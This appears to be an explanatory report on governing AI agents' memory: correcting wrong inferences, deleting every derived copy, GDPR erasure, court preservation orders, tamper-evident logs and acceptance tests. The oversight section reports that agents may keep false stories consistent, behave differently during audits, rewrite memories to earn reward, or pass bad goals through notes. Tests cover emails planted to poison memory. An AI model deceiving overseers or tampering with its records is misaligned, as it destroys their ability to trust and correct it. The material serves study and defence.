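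The reference to purpose gives a legal reason to store events separately from facts. If Maya works until six, "Maya is unavailable in the afternoons" is inaccurate when the agent uses it to answer clients, but the record of her remark in March about morning calls is still accurate. A provider can therefore correct the conclusion and keep the record, if it still has a reason to keep it.

A correction should also reach everything derived from the wrong entry, since each derived entry about Maya is personal data that must be accurate. Correcting only the source may achieve little. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from earlier, harmful ones. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

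Article 18 of the GDPR also lets someone who disputes the accuracy of their data ask the controller to restrict use of the data while checking it. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient of the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A designer can build in both requirements by suspending an entry as soon as the user disputes it and recording which other agents received it.

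Article 12 normally gives a controller a month to respond to a request, which is too slow for an agent that answers clients every day. Direct editing is faster if users can find it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should stop developers from hiding memory controls in a settings menu, for example through rules on how many clicks it takes to reach them.

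### Defaults and requests for consent

Memory is on by default for individual Claude users but not for organisations. People who never open the settings keep whatever the default is. If memory is on, they get its benefits, but some will believe that the assistant forgets each chat. If it is off, nobody builds up a profile unknowingly, but many people who would like the feature may never discover it.

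Where a provider relies on consent under the GDPR, the user has to take a clear affirmative action, and a pre-ticked box does not count. Consent is not the only legal basis for processing ordinary data, so turning memory on by default is not automatically unlawful. For an agent that reads mail, though, opt-in is the better choice, because its memory will include things Maya never typed and the provider can easily ask her during setup.

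A single request for permission at sign-up is easy to answer, but it covers entries that nobody can foresee. Asking at every save lets users judge each entry but interrupts them often. If Maya's agent proposed 1,000 entries a year, she would face about four questions every working day, most of them about trivial matters.

One compromise is to let users set a standing rule for each category of information. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, which does this for 15 categories, including health, finances, negative self-image and family matters. It protects all of them by default, but users can change the selection. When a conversation touches a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory unless the user overrides it. Fifteen people compared FENCE with an interface where they could only review and delete entries afterwards. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and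 they valued setting rules once instead of managing each disclosure. The sessions lasted about an hour, so they don't show whether people would keep their rules up to date.

Users can also review memories as they work. In the MemoSync system, a coding agent proposes memories and reports which ones it uses, and the developer edits them and decides whether each applies to one session, one project or everything. Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with automatic memory and with a file that participants maintained by hand. Each of the 132 participants worked on two programming projects over several sessions. Those using MemoSync performed significantly better and, on average, had the closest match between what they expected the agent to remember and what it had stored. They checked the memory much more but reported no higher workload. However, programmers already expect to review an agent's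 output, and people who use an agent to avoid paperwork may have less patience for it.

| When the software asks | What it suits in Maya's memory | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at sign-up | Turning memory on at all | She cannot foresee what it will save |
| Once per category | Health, finances, other people's affairs | Depends on a classifier |
| In a weekly or monthly list | Inferences and ordinary preferences | A wrong entry can act before she sees it |
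| At each save | A new procedure, or an opted-in sensitive topic | Too many questions if used for everything |

Maya's agent could use all four, as long as it rarely uses the last. It doesn't need to ask about a preference she states, since she can see it in the list. It should ask about an inference that would make it turn down work or spend money, and wait for her answer, because she may already have lost a client by the time she reads a monthly list.

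### Correcting "Maya refuses all afternoon work"

In July a client asks whether Maya can finish a short translation by 5 p.m., and her agent declines. A source link under the message leads to the memory entry "Maya refuses all afternoon work", which she never said. The entry began as an inference that she is unavailable in the afternoons, and a later rewrite turned it into a refusal. Her calendar seemed to support the inference because it shows no afternoon calls, but she spends her afternoons translating.

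When Maya marks the entry as wrong, the software stops using it at once. It then offers her a text box, where she writes "I take calls before lunch and translate in the afternoon". Next it follows the provenance links in both directions:

| What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maya's remark in March and the calendar records | Leaves them unchanged, because they are accurate |
| "Maya is unavailable in the afternoons" | Withdraws it, because it contains the same mistake |
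| "Maya refuses all afternoon work" | Replaces it with her own sentence, labelled as stated by her |
| A summary of her working habits | Rewrites it from the corrected entries |
| A procedure that declines jobs due after noon | Suspends it until she approves a new version |
| A copy of her availability held by the client's scheduling agent | Sends that agent the correction |

The correction also has to persist through the next consolidation. Her calendar will still show no afternoon calls, so the process could produce the same wrong conclusion in August. The software should compare every new inference about her availability with her own statement. If the two conflict, it should ask her.

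The same repair would be less certain in current products. In Claude, Maya could edit the topic, and the change would apply from her next conversation. In ChatGPT, she could correct the summary if the claim appeared there, or say in a chat that the claim was wrong. "Don't mention this again" would be the wrong choice, because an agent could stop mentioning her supposed refusal and still turn down the work.

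Correcting the memory will not bring back jobs the agent has already declined, so the software should list every message the agent sent while relying on the entry. Maya can then write to those clients herself.

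## Making deletion reach every copy

Maya can correct a wrong entry by replacing it with a true one. But suppose she opted in to having her agent remember her migraine diagnosis, which is true, and now wants every record of it deleted. The agent has already used it in several places.

| Where the diagnosis survives | What might be there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | A chat about her migraines, and the emails with her doctor's office | Deleting the chat, and deleting the emails or barring the agent from reading them |
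| Saved entry | "Maya has migraines" | Deleting the entry |
| Summary | "Maya often cancels morning calls because of migraines" | Rewriting the summary from other sources |
| Search index | The embedding of each of these texts | Removing the embeddings and rebuilding the index file |
| Learned procedure | "If Maya cancels before 10 a.m., assume a migraine and clear her day" | Withdrawing the procedure and writing a new one |
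| Another agent's store | A note that the calendar agent made | Sending that agent a deletion request and checking its reply |
| Backups | Last Monday's copy of everything above | Letting the backup expire, or destroying the key that decrypts it |
| Logs | The text that the software gave the model for past answers | Deleting or redacting those passages |

Lin and colleagues list most of these places and warn that deleting only the visible entry can leave other copies that the software can still retrieve.

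A deleted entry can stay on the disk because many databases mark its space as free without overwriting it, and some search indexes only hide a deleted embedding. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and then deleted the messages that contained them. All 35 messages were still in the database file. For 26 of the secrets, the researchers could pick out the true sentence from 100 candidates using only the leftover embeddings.

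They also found that the memory product Mem0 copies deleted text into a history table. After they deleted every memory about three secrets, no active memory mentioned them, but all three were still in Mem0's files. Such a history is useful for undoing mistakes, but keeping the text does not satisfy a request to forget it.

### What happens when a user deletes a chat

In Anthropic's older memory design, Claude kept one summary of a user's chats, and deleting a conversation removed its contents from the summary within 24 hours. In the 2026 design, Claude saves separate entries during a chat, and these remain after the user deletes the conversation. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to delete a fact to remove it from every source where it appears.

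| Rule | What it protects | What may surprise Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's older design | Her privacy, because one action removes both the chat and what Claude learned from it | Claude forgets her preference for mornings when she clears out old chats |
| Claude's 2026 design | Useful memories, which survive when she clears out old chats | Claude still remembers her diagnosis after she deletes the chat about it |
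| ChatGPT | Each source, because deleting one leaves the others alone | The diagnosis can come back from a source she overlooked |

Maya should delete the sources as well as the memory, or the diagnosis may return. ChatGPT's sources include the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading anything new in it, but past chats that used the app's data remain. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and if she turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

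Her mail is harder to deal with. Deleting the emails from her doctor's office isn't a good solution because Maya may want to keep them, and disconnecting the account isn't either because her agent needs access to her mail to do its job. A designer could add a third option that leaves a message in her mailbox but stops the agent from reading it or saving anything from it.

Both of Claude's rules are reasonable, because "delete this chat" and "forget this fact" are different requests. When Maya deletes a chat, the software could avoid guessing which one she means by showing her the entries that came from it, with the sensitive ones already selected for deletion. This is possible only if each entry links to its source.

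### Testing what an agent can still reveal

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deleting a message makes an agent forget it. The researchers gave an agent an invented code, had the software summarise its records, and then deleted the record containing the code. To rule out lucky guesses, they put a matched agent through the same steps but never gave it the code.

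Asking one direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used new templates. The matched agents never produced it. The recoveries are to be expected, because the "summary" was the text of the records joined word for word.

In a second, more demanding test, the memory contained the three parts of a code in separate records, but not the whole code. Given a public rule for combining the parts, three fairly small models rebuilt the code in 62–99% of cases. When the memory lacked one part, they never rebuilt the full code, but they usually revealed the other two parts.

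Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. The researchers' software had a complete list of which summaries drew on each record, but a real product may not.

Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter that stores a keyed fingerprint of a deleted value and refuses to save the same value again. A designer could use such fingerprints to reapply deletions after restoring a backup, without keeping a readable list of what users deleted. The filter recognises only exact matches, so it might block "migraine" but allow "bad headaches". Anyone with the key could also find a deleted diagnosis by trying a list of common illnesses.

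The experiments also show how a test can miss a leak. In one setup, the scoring software recorded no recoveries for two of the models, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The models had put the code in a field the software didn't check, so a tester should search the whole reply.

### How LinEra deletes everything built from a message

Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, makes derived memories unreadable without having to find them. It works as follows:

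1. The software encrypts each entry with its own key. It computes the key for an original message from a master secret.
2. When the agent writes a summary, the software records everything in the context window as the summary's "parents". It computes the summary's key from the parents' keys and one further value from the master secret.
3. To forget a message, the software alters the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key. The keys of unrelated messages still work.
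4. Without the message's key, nobody can compute the key of a summary built from it, or of anything built from that summary.

For an original message o, the key is k(o) = F(S, o), where S is the master secret and F is the function that produces keys from it. For a derived entry with parents p₁ to pₘ, the key is

k(o) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₘ), F(S, o))

where H is a one-way function. Losing any one parent's key therefore makes the derived entry unreadable, including any copies of it in backups.

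The software counts everything in the context window as a parent because the model could have used a detail from any of it. Ameur and colleagues also tried recording only the three most similar items as parents. Some summaries then revealed the topic of a deleted secret, because the software had left the message containing the secret off their lists of parents.

In the largest test of LinEra, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote memories from all ten LoCoMo conversations, which contained 71 planted secrets. The researchers then deleted the messages with the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had a separate, unrelated key, and none with LinEra.

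This protection works only if the attacker never obtained an earlier master secret. If Monday's backup includes Monday's master secret, anyone who has the backup can still read Maya's diagnosis. The operator therefore has to keep the master secret out of ordinary backups, for example by storing it in a dedicated security chip.

### Why small summaries are easier to delete from

LinEra also destroys harmless entries that the agent wrote while the deleted message was in its context window. If a user forgets a random share p of all messages, an entry built from f messages survives with a probability of about

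(1 − p)^f

Suppose Maya forgets 1% of her messages. An entry built from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one built from 100 has only a 37% chance.

Ameur and colleagues compared summaries of whole sessions with facts extracted from windows of four turns (one message each). They scored answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. They asked only questions whose original evidence had not been deleted, so the losses below are side effects of deletion.

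| | Whole-session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Turns behind each entry, on average | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived entries erased after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| F1 before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 after also rewriting what was lost | 27.9 | 31.8 |

A designer who expects deletion requests should therefore build each lasting entry from a few messages. In this test, small windows also produced better answers before any deletion. Rewriting took less work too, because the system had to redo 57 short windows compared with 169 session summaries.

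The problem was partly length and partly that the agent read earlier memories when it summarised a session. Each summary therefore also depended on all the messages behind those memories. In a run with a smaller model, forgetting 1% of turns erased 74.8% of derived entries. Ameur and colleagues calculate that it would have erased 18.9% if each summary had depended only on its own session.

Some summaries have to cover a long period, such as one of Maya's working habits over three months. The software can treat these as temporary and rebuild them from small facts whenever she deletes something. Tracing is still necessary with small windows, because the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word into facts from small windows, compared with 60 into session summaries.

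Adding LinEra to an existing product without changing its message windows could delete far more than the user intended. Mem0, for example, shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts memories. In a trial with 60 messages, forgetting the ones that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories. If Maya's agent worked this way, asking it to forget one remark about migraines could erase much of what it had learned since.

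LinEra cannot reach a copy that left the system before the deletion request, such as a note in a client's scheduling agent. It also misses anything a tool reads from memory if the software doesn't record the read. Since nobody can reverse the deletion, the software should show Maya which entries she will lose and then ask her to confirm.

### Procedures that outlive their source

Learned procedures can also carry the effects of an entry after it is deleted. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote reusable skills while it worked on 50 computer tasks over five rounds. Its earlier skills were in the context window when it wrote new ones. Its success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, then fell to 50.0% by the fifth, as the number of skills grew from 105 to 179.

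Removing eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Removing everything derived from them as well recovered 6.7 points. For example, one faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two more. These remained after the researchers removed the first, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

The agent attempted each task three times, for 150 attempts in total, so 1.7 points is only two or three attempts, and the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Removing every descendant may also have discarded some useful skills, which could explain part of the remaining loss. Shang and colleagues got better results by testing skills before letting the agent use them. Its success rate reached 72% with only 37 skills, which supports reviewing a procedure before its first use.

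In Maya's case, the procedure that assumes a migraine might give rise to a second procedure, "Decline urgent work on the day after a canceled morning call". A search for "migraine" would not find the second procedure, but a link to the first would.

### Facts the agent can work out again

Even after a message and everything derived from it are deleted, other records can still reveal the same fact. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into fifteen invented conversation histories, each covering one to three months. One or more messages state each secret, and about eight others hint at it. No single hint reveals the secret, but many combinations do.

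They define a deletion X as successful if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S ∈ 𝒮

where D is the set of messages that state the secret, and 𝒮 contains every smallest combination of hints that implies it. The deletion must therefore remove all the direct statements and at least one message from each combination. If Maya's pharmacy visits and canceled calls together suggest her diagnosis, removing either would break that combination. A receipt for migraine medicine might belong to another.

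The researchers tested five memory designs with four models, using multiple-choice questions that a model could decline to answer. They first let the model use its normal search, then gave it all the surviving hints directly.

| What the software deleted | Secrets recovered through normal search | Secrets recovered from all surviving hints |
|---|---|---|
| The direct statements and everything derived from them | 17–77% | 85–99% |
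| Ten more messages, chosen by a model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An assistant can therefore seem to have forgotten a secret because its search missed the hints. A later search might find them if the user asks a different question or an update improves the search engine.

Ten extra deletions should have been enough, since removing three well-chosen hints was enough on average and no secret required more than five. But the software chose the ten from the 20 messages its search returned, and these included only about half of the hints. In a smaller test, deleting all 20 lowered recovery from the surviving hints by at most 6.5 percentage points more than deleting the chosen ten. Choosing ten from 60 messages lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

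The hints that were hardest to find shared names with the request but little other wording. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Separate messages mention the contract, the firm's owner and the couple's relationship. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following the names in the request would lead to enough of these messages.

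The percentages do not show how often real secrets would leak, because the researchers designed the hints to imply the secrets and gave the model exactly the right messages from histories of about 2,900 messages. An intruder would have to find those messages first.

Removing the hints can also do more harm than leaving them. Maya needs her calendar, and she may prefer to keep her pharmacy visits in it. The agent could tell her that it has deleted the diagnosis but some calendar entries still suggest an illness, and offer to relabel those entries "busy". It should not claim to have forgotten everything.

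### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can require a controller to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, sets out these grounds in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

- The purpose no longer requires the data.
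- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- The controller collected the data from a child for an online service, on the basis of consent.

Maya can rely on the second ground, because she has withdrawn the consent that let the agent save her diagnosis. The provider could refuse only if it needed the data for one of five purposes:

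- freedom of expression and information
- a duty under EU or national law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair
- making or defending legal claims

An exception covers only the processing its purpose requires, so it may apply to one copy and not another. If a client's employee asked for erasure, tax law might require Maya to keep an invoice with the employee's name on it. That requirement would not justify keeping the name in her agent's summary of the client.

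As with corrections, the controller must normally tell other recipients about an erasure, so Maya's provider needs a record of which other agents received the diagnosis.

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how 764 organisations handle erasure and rated overall compliance as average. Recurring problems included difficulty deleting data from backups and the use of ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. The EDPB recognises that organisations may need more guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups, so a designer cannot rely on a settled number of days.

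A cautious provider could keep backups for a short, published period, reapply deletions whenever it restores one, and tell Maya when the last copy will expire. Destroying the encryption keys would be faster, and Ameur and colleagues argue that it would also let an operator show that no key can decrypt the data. But Article 17 does not specify whether unreadable data counts as erased, so the provider should get legal advice before relying on this method alone.

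### When a court orders a provider to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete. In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

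OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It also applied to most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. If Maya had deleted a chat about her migraines from a Plus account that June, it would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI would have had to keep its copy beyond the usual 30 days.

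ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt from the order, and so were developers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI still stored Enterprise chats. The judge clarified at a hearing that the order did not cover them, but another judge could decide differently. Under zero data retention, OpenAI never stored the prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving output for accounts linked to listed website domains, wherever the users were. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was holding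 data from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

For users in Europe, the order conflicted with the promise of erasure. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU law or the law of a member state, and a US court order does not create such a duty by itself. A provider might instead rely on the exception for legal claims. OpenAI responded to the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying that it was complying because it had to follow the law. It added that the demand fell short of its privacy standards and that it was challenging the demand.

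LinEra would not have avoided the order either. Once a court requires a provider to preserve data, the provider must also stop destroying the keys. A deletion promise should therefore mention legal holds, and the provider should tell users when one affects their data, if the law allows it.

The surest protection is not to store the data. If Maya's passport number exists only on her own device, her agent's provider could be ordered to preserve the placeholder but not the number.

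## Keeping records for overseers and testing the design

An overseer sometimes needs information that a careful designer would delete. If Maya's agent pays the wrong account, she can find out why only if the software recorded what the agent read, saved and did.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that remembering their own actions could make agents easier or harder to control. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people need an accurate record to consult later, both to learn what it did and to explain why. An operator can also steer an agent by choosing which memories it has. An agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than most other information, because the agent can look up public facts on the internet, but its history exists only where the operator stores it.

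DeChant also describes four risks:

- Deception: an agent that remembers what it did and what it told people can keep a false story consistent.
- Unwanted retention: an agent may remember things its user wanted to keep private, and a company or government could then obtain them.
- Unpredictable use: a household robot that saw its owner borrow sugar next door might later walk into the neighbor's apartment for some, without understanding that the owner had asked first.
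- Awareness of its situation: an agent could learn when safety audits take place and behave differently during them.

As evidence for the risk of deception, DeChant cites a simulated experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad also helps a model plan within a single task, so the result is weak evidence about memory that lasts for months.

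### Four principles and two products

DeChant proposes four principles in response. Anthropic's consumer version of Claude and its memory stores for developers meet most of them:

| Principle | Consumer Claude | Memory stores |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | Met: users can read every topic | Met: memories are text documents |
| Users can add and delete memories | Mostly met: Claude refuses a few categories, such as government ID numbers | Met for developers, who decide what their own users can do |
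| Memories are separable from the rest of the system | Met: users can pause memory without losing it | Met: a developer can start a session without a store |
| The agent cannot edit its memories | Not met: Claude saves and updates topics itself | Not met by default: the agent can write unless the developer makes the store read-only |

DeChant's idea of interpretability includes both readable text and people's ability to ask whether an agent has ever done something, or how one occasion differed from another. A memory store can hold 10,000 documents, so Maya could read any one of them and still struggle to answer such a question.

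The ban on editing is meant to keep memories accurate. If an agent's reward depends on its own report of its performance, it could earn more reward by changing its memory of what it did than by doing better. But a strict ban would also stop the agent from updating a note when Maya's routine changes. A designer can avoid this problem by letting the agent rewrite its notes but not a separate log of its actions.

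### A log the agent cannot rewrite

Suppose Maya's agent writes in its notes, "Checked the new account number on the supplier's website". This might be true, or the model might have misread an email that mentioned the website. An overseer can't tell which from the notes alone, but can check a log kept by the software that runs the agent, which would include any visit to the site.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do. They classify links between steps by whether the software logged them as they happened, a person or model inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them itself. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest evidence.

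A complete log can show that a fraudster's email was in the context window when the agent prepared a payment, but not whether the agent would have acted differently without the email. To find that out, someone would have to run the task again with the email removed.

An overseer should also read the agent's notes. Lin and colleagues report experiments in which agents given bad goals passed those goals on to later agents through stored notes.

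The log also needs protection from the people who run the system. None of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed showed that later changes to the log would be detectable. That is acceptable when developers are debugging their own agent, but not when Maya suspects that the provider's software made a mistake, because the provider could edit the evidence.

A common remedy is to give each log entry a fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Removing or reordering entries changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who saved a copy of the latest one can detect the change. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the log's structure, meaning its steps, their order and the links between them. The provider could then remove Maya's diagnosis from the log without changing the fingerprints, but it could also rewrite the text of an entry without anyone noticing.

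### Version history in Anthropic's memory stores

Anthropic's memory stores add a new version each time a memory changes, and the agent cannot alter earlier versions. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records when the change happened and whether it created, modified or deleted the memory. It also identifies the user, service account, API key (a credential for a program) or agent session that made the change.

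Suppose Maya's agent reads a malicious email on March 3 and rewrites the expenses procedure. The history would contain the procedure's text before and after the change, and would attribute the change to the agent's session. It would not include the name of the person who started the session, so an investigator would have to look that up. The session's event log lists the files the agent read and wrote in the store.

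Anthropic keeps versions of a memory for 30 days, but if the memory still exists, it keeps the latest versions regardless of their age. A procedure that changes twice a year may therefore have a much longer history than one that changes every day. Thirty days can be too short for Maya, who may not hear about a missing payment for two or three months. Developers who need a longer history have to export it.

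If Maya's provider deletes her diagnosis from a store, an earlier version in the history still contains it. The history keeps versions for at least 30 days, so the provider should redact that version instead of waiting for it to expire.

Redaction removes a version's content, file path, size and hash (a fingerprint of the text), but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Removing the path is necessary because a file name like "migraines" would reveal a diagnosis on its own. Removing the hash stops anyone from using it to confirm a guess about the text. Developers cannot redact the current version of a memory until they replace that version or delete the memory.

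Redacting a version always removes all of its content. If the diagnosis is one line in a document about Maya's preferences, redacting every version that contains it also removes the history of those preferences. Sensitive entries should therefore have their own documents.

Claude's Team and Enterprise plans provide much less history. Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits a memory. Suppose the translation agency finds that Claude has been quoting an outdated price from Maya's memory. The agency could export her current entries, but it would have no log showing whether she had edited the price.

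The log could record only that a member edited a work-related entry on a certain date, without the text. This gives employees some protection, because a detailed log would let an employer see that someone had removed an entry about their health.

### When an auditor cannot read the memory

Some systems store memory as numbers, not text. In MemT-1.0, which Lin and colleagues describe, each update changes a matrix, a grid of numbers that the model uses to recall earlier information. Like Google's Titans, MemT-1.0 has no separate memory entries, so an engineer correcting what it stored about Maya's preference for mornings would need evidence of which updates affected what the model later recalled.

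Other systems save a model's cached internal state for reuse, as the recommendation system KVUse does with user profiles. Reading the original text may not be enough to audit such a system. Lin and colleagues cite research in which a model could make different decisions when it reused a saved state than when it processed the same visible text again. The saved state still carried information from the context in which it was created.

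Compressing this state can cause further changes. In another cited experiment, compression changed which requests a model refused but barely affected a standard measure of how well the model predicts text.

An auditor can test numerical memory by asking the agent questions and comparing its behavior with and without a particular update. DeChant accepts indirect methods like this if they give accurate and complete information, but a limited set of questions cannot prove that a fact is absent from the memory. It is safer for Maya's agent to treat text as the official memory and any numerical state as a temporary copy. The software would discard and rebuild that copy whenever the text changed, and record the text and model used to build it.

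### How much the log should contain

A complete log would contain every email the agent read, including the exchange with Maya's doctor's office, so it would bring together all the information that the tiers keep apart. Wang and colleagues point out that minimising a log conflicts with making it verifiable, because an auditor may need to check the private text that a provider removes.

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which are those whose failure could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the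 results.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations that use high-risk systems have a similar duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery and toys, they begin on August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

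Maya's agent is probably not high-risk, because it handles her own mail and invoices. A similar agent could be high-risk if the translation agency used it to decide which translators receive work. In that case, if the required logs included the memory store's history, the agency would have to keep that history for longer than 30 days.

For most systems, Article 12 does not explicitly require the full text of everything the AI reads. A designer can therefore choose between several kinds of log:

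| Log | What an overseer can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free: times, entry numbers, actions, links and who acted | Which entry led to a payment, and who last changed it | It does not show what the entry said |
| Full text for a short period | Exactly what the agent read and did | The text is gone if someone discovers the problem later |
| Full text with restricted access | The same, for as long as the log lasts | Staff may misuse their access, and a court may order disclosure |

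A log can reveal private information even if it omits the contents of memory entries. If the agent opens an entry labelled "health" whenever Maya cancels a call, the pattern suggests an illness. The log should use random entry numbers and leave out sensitivity labels.

Maya's provider could combine these approaches by keeping a content-free log for 12 months and a full-text log for 30 days. Maya could read the full-text log at any time, but the provider's staff would have to give a reason to open it, and the software would record each access. If she reported a problem, the provider could keep the relevant passages until it was resolved. When she deleted an entry, its text would disappear from the full-text log immediately, but the content-free log would still record the deletion.

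The disadvantage is that if Maya discovered a fraud after two months, the log would show which entry led to the payment but not the entry's wording. She might still have the email in her mailbox.

### The requirements of Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin and colleagues propose five requirements for an agent's memory, which they call Verifiable Memory Governance (VMG). An evaluator first states which stores, logs, caches and backups the assessment covers, and then checks the following:

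- **Authorised writes:** every entry has an authenticated source that had permission to write it. The agent's own claim that someone approved the entry is not enough.
- **Visible provenance:** an authorised auditor can trace every entry, through any summaries or merges, to the events it came from.
- **Scoped retrieval:** a search returns only entries that the person or agent making the request may currently read.
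- **Rollback:** the operator can restore an earlier memory while preserving later deletions and withdrawals of access.
- **Verified forgetting:** after a deletion, the probability that a test question exposes the deleted information is no higher than a limit ε, which the evaluator sets in advance.

A system has to meet all five, so excellent provenance cannot make up for a leak. Because an agent with an almost empty memory could pass, Lin and colleagues add a condition for usefulness:

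U ≥ u_min > U₀

Here U is the agent's score on permitted tasks that depend on memory, U₀ is its score with memory turned off, and u_min is the lowest acceptable score. The evaluator also sets u_min before testing.

VMG is a specification, and Lin and colleagues do not report testing a complete product against it, but they did compare published descriptions of two memory systems. The description of Mem0 did not specify a dedicated way to authorise writes or roll back the memory. The description of MemOS, which shares authors with the survey, included provenance, access scopes and rollback, but only tests could show how well these features work.

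The requirements do not guarantee that an entry is true, because an authorised tool can repeat a fraudster's account number. The agent would still need a separate check before making a payment.

### Acceptance tests for Maya's agent

Maya's provider could turn these requirements into tests and run them before releasing the agent and after every major update. The tests should use a copy of the system with invented data. The thresholds below are judgment calls, and a provider could choose stricter ones.

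| Requirement | Test | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised writes | Send 300 emails and web pages that try to plant a trusted fact or a procedure, and make 100 legitimate requests to save something | None of the 300 succeeds, and the software saves at least 95 of the 100 |
| Visible provenance | Select 300 entries, including summaries of summaries, and compare their links with a separate record of what the agent read | All 300 link to every source |
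| Scoped retrieval | Make 300 searches as the bookkeeper, the translation agency and various clients | No search returns a forbidden entry |
| Rollback | Restore 20 earlier memories after deleting entries and changing permissions | All 20 match the expected result, and each takes less than an hour |
| Verified forgetting | Delete 300 invented private details, then ask several direct and indirect questions about each | No answer reveals a deleted detail |
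| Usefulness | Give the agent 100 tasks that depend on memory, such as using the right rate on an invoice | It completes at least 85 with memory and no more than 50 without it |

Finding no failures in 300 trials is good evidence that the agent's true failure rate is below 1%, though it does not prove that the agent never fails. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be about 5% (0.99^300). With only 30 trials, that chance would be 74%.

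This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will face in use. Real attackers change methods when one fails, so the testers should revise their emails after seeing how the software responds.

Before deleting the private details, the testers should confirm that their questions can reveal them. Otherwise, a perfect score might only mean that the questions were poor. The testers also have to state whether the agent can still read mail during the test, since it could relearn a deleted detail from it.

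The testers should check the agent's answers as well as its search results, because a summary of Maya's income could reveal a client's confidential rate even if the search never returned that rate.

Permissions also need testing over time. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing cases where someone keeps access, loses it, or loses and regains it. If Maya's bookkeeper loses access to the rate, the agent must leave it out of the next report. If the bookkeeper regains access, the agent must provide the rate again, even if its memory contains an earlier refusal. An agent that always refused would protect the rate but fail the test when access is restored.

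### Restoring a memory without undoing a deletion

In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a copy of an agent's whole memory after every change. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo changes. The system then looks for the matching version, restores it, and removes all later versions from the history.

Restoring the earlier memory worked better than telling a model to ignore what came later. On LoCoMo questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 36.1 after a rollback, compared with 19.3 when it was given the whole history and told to answer as if the later events had not happened.

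Choosing the right version was harder. The software selected it for only 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo, so Maya should see what a rollback would change before she approves it.

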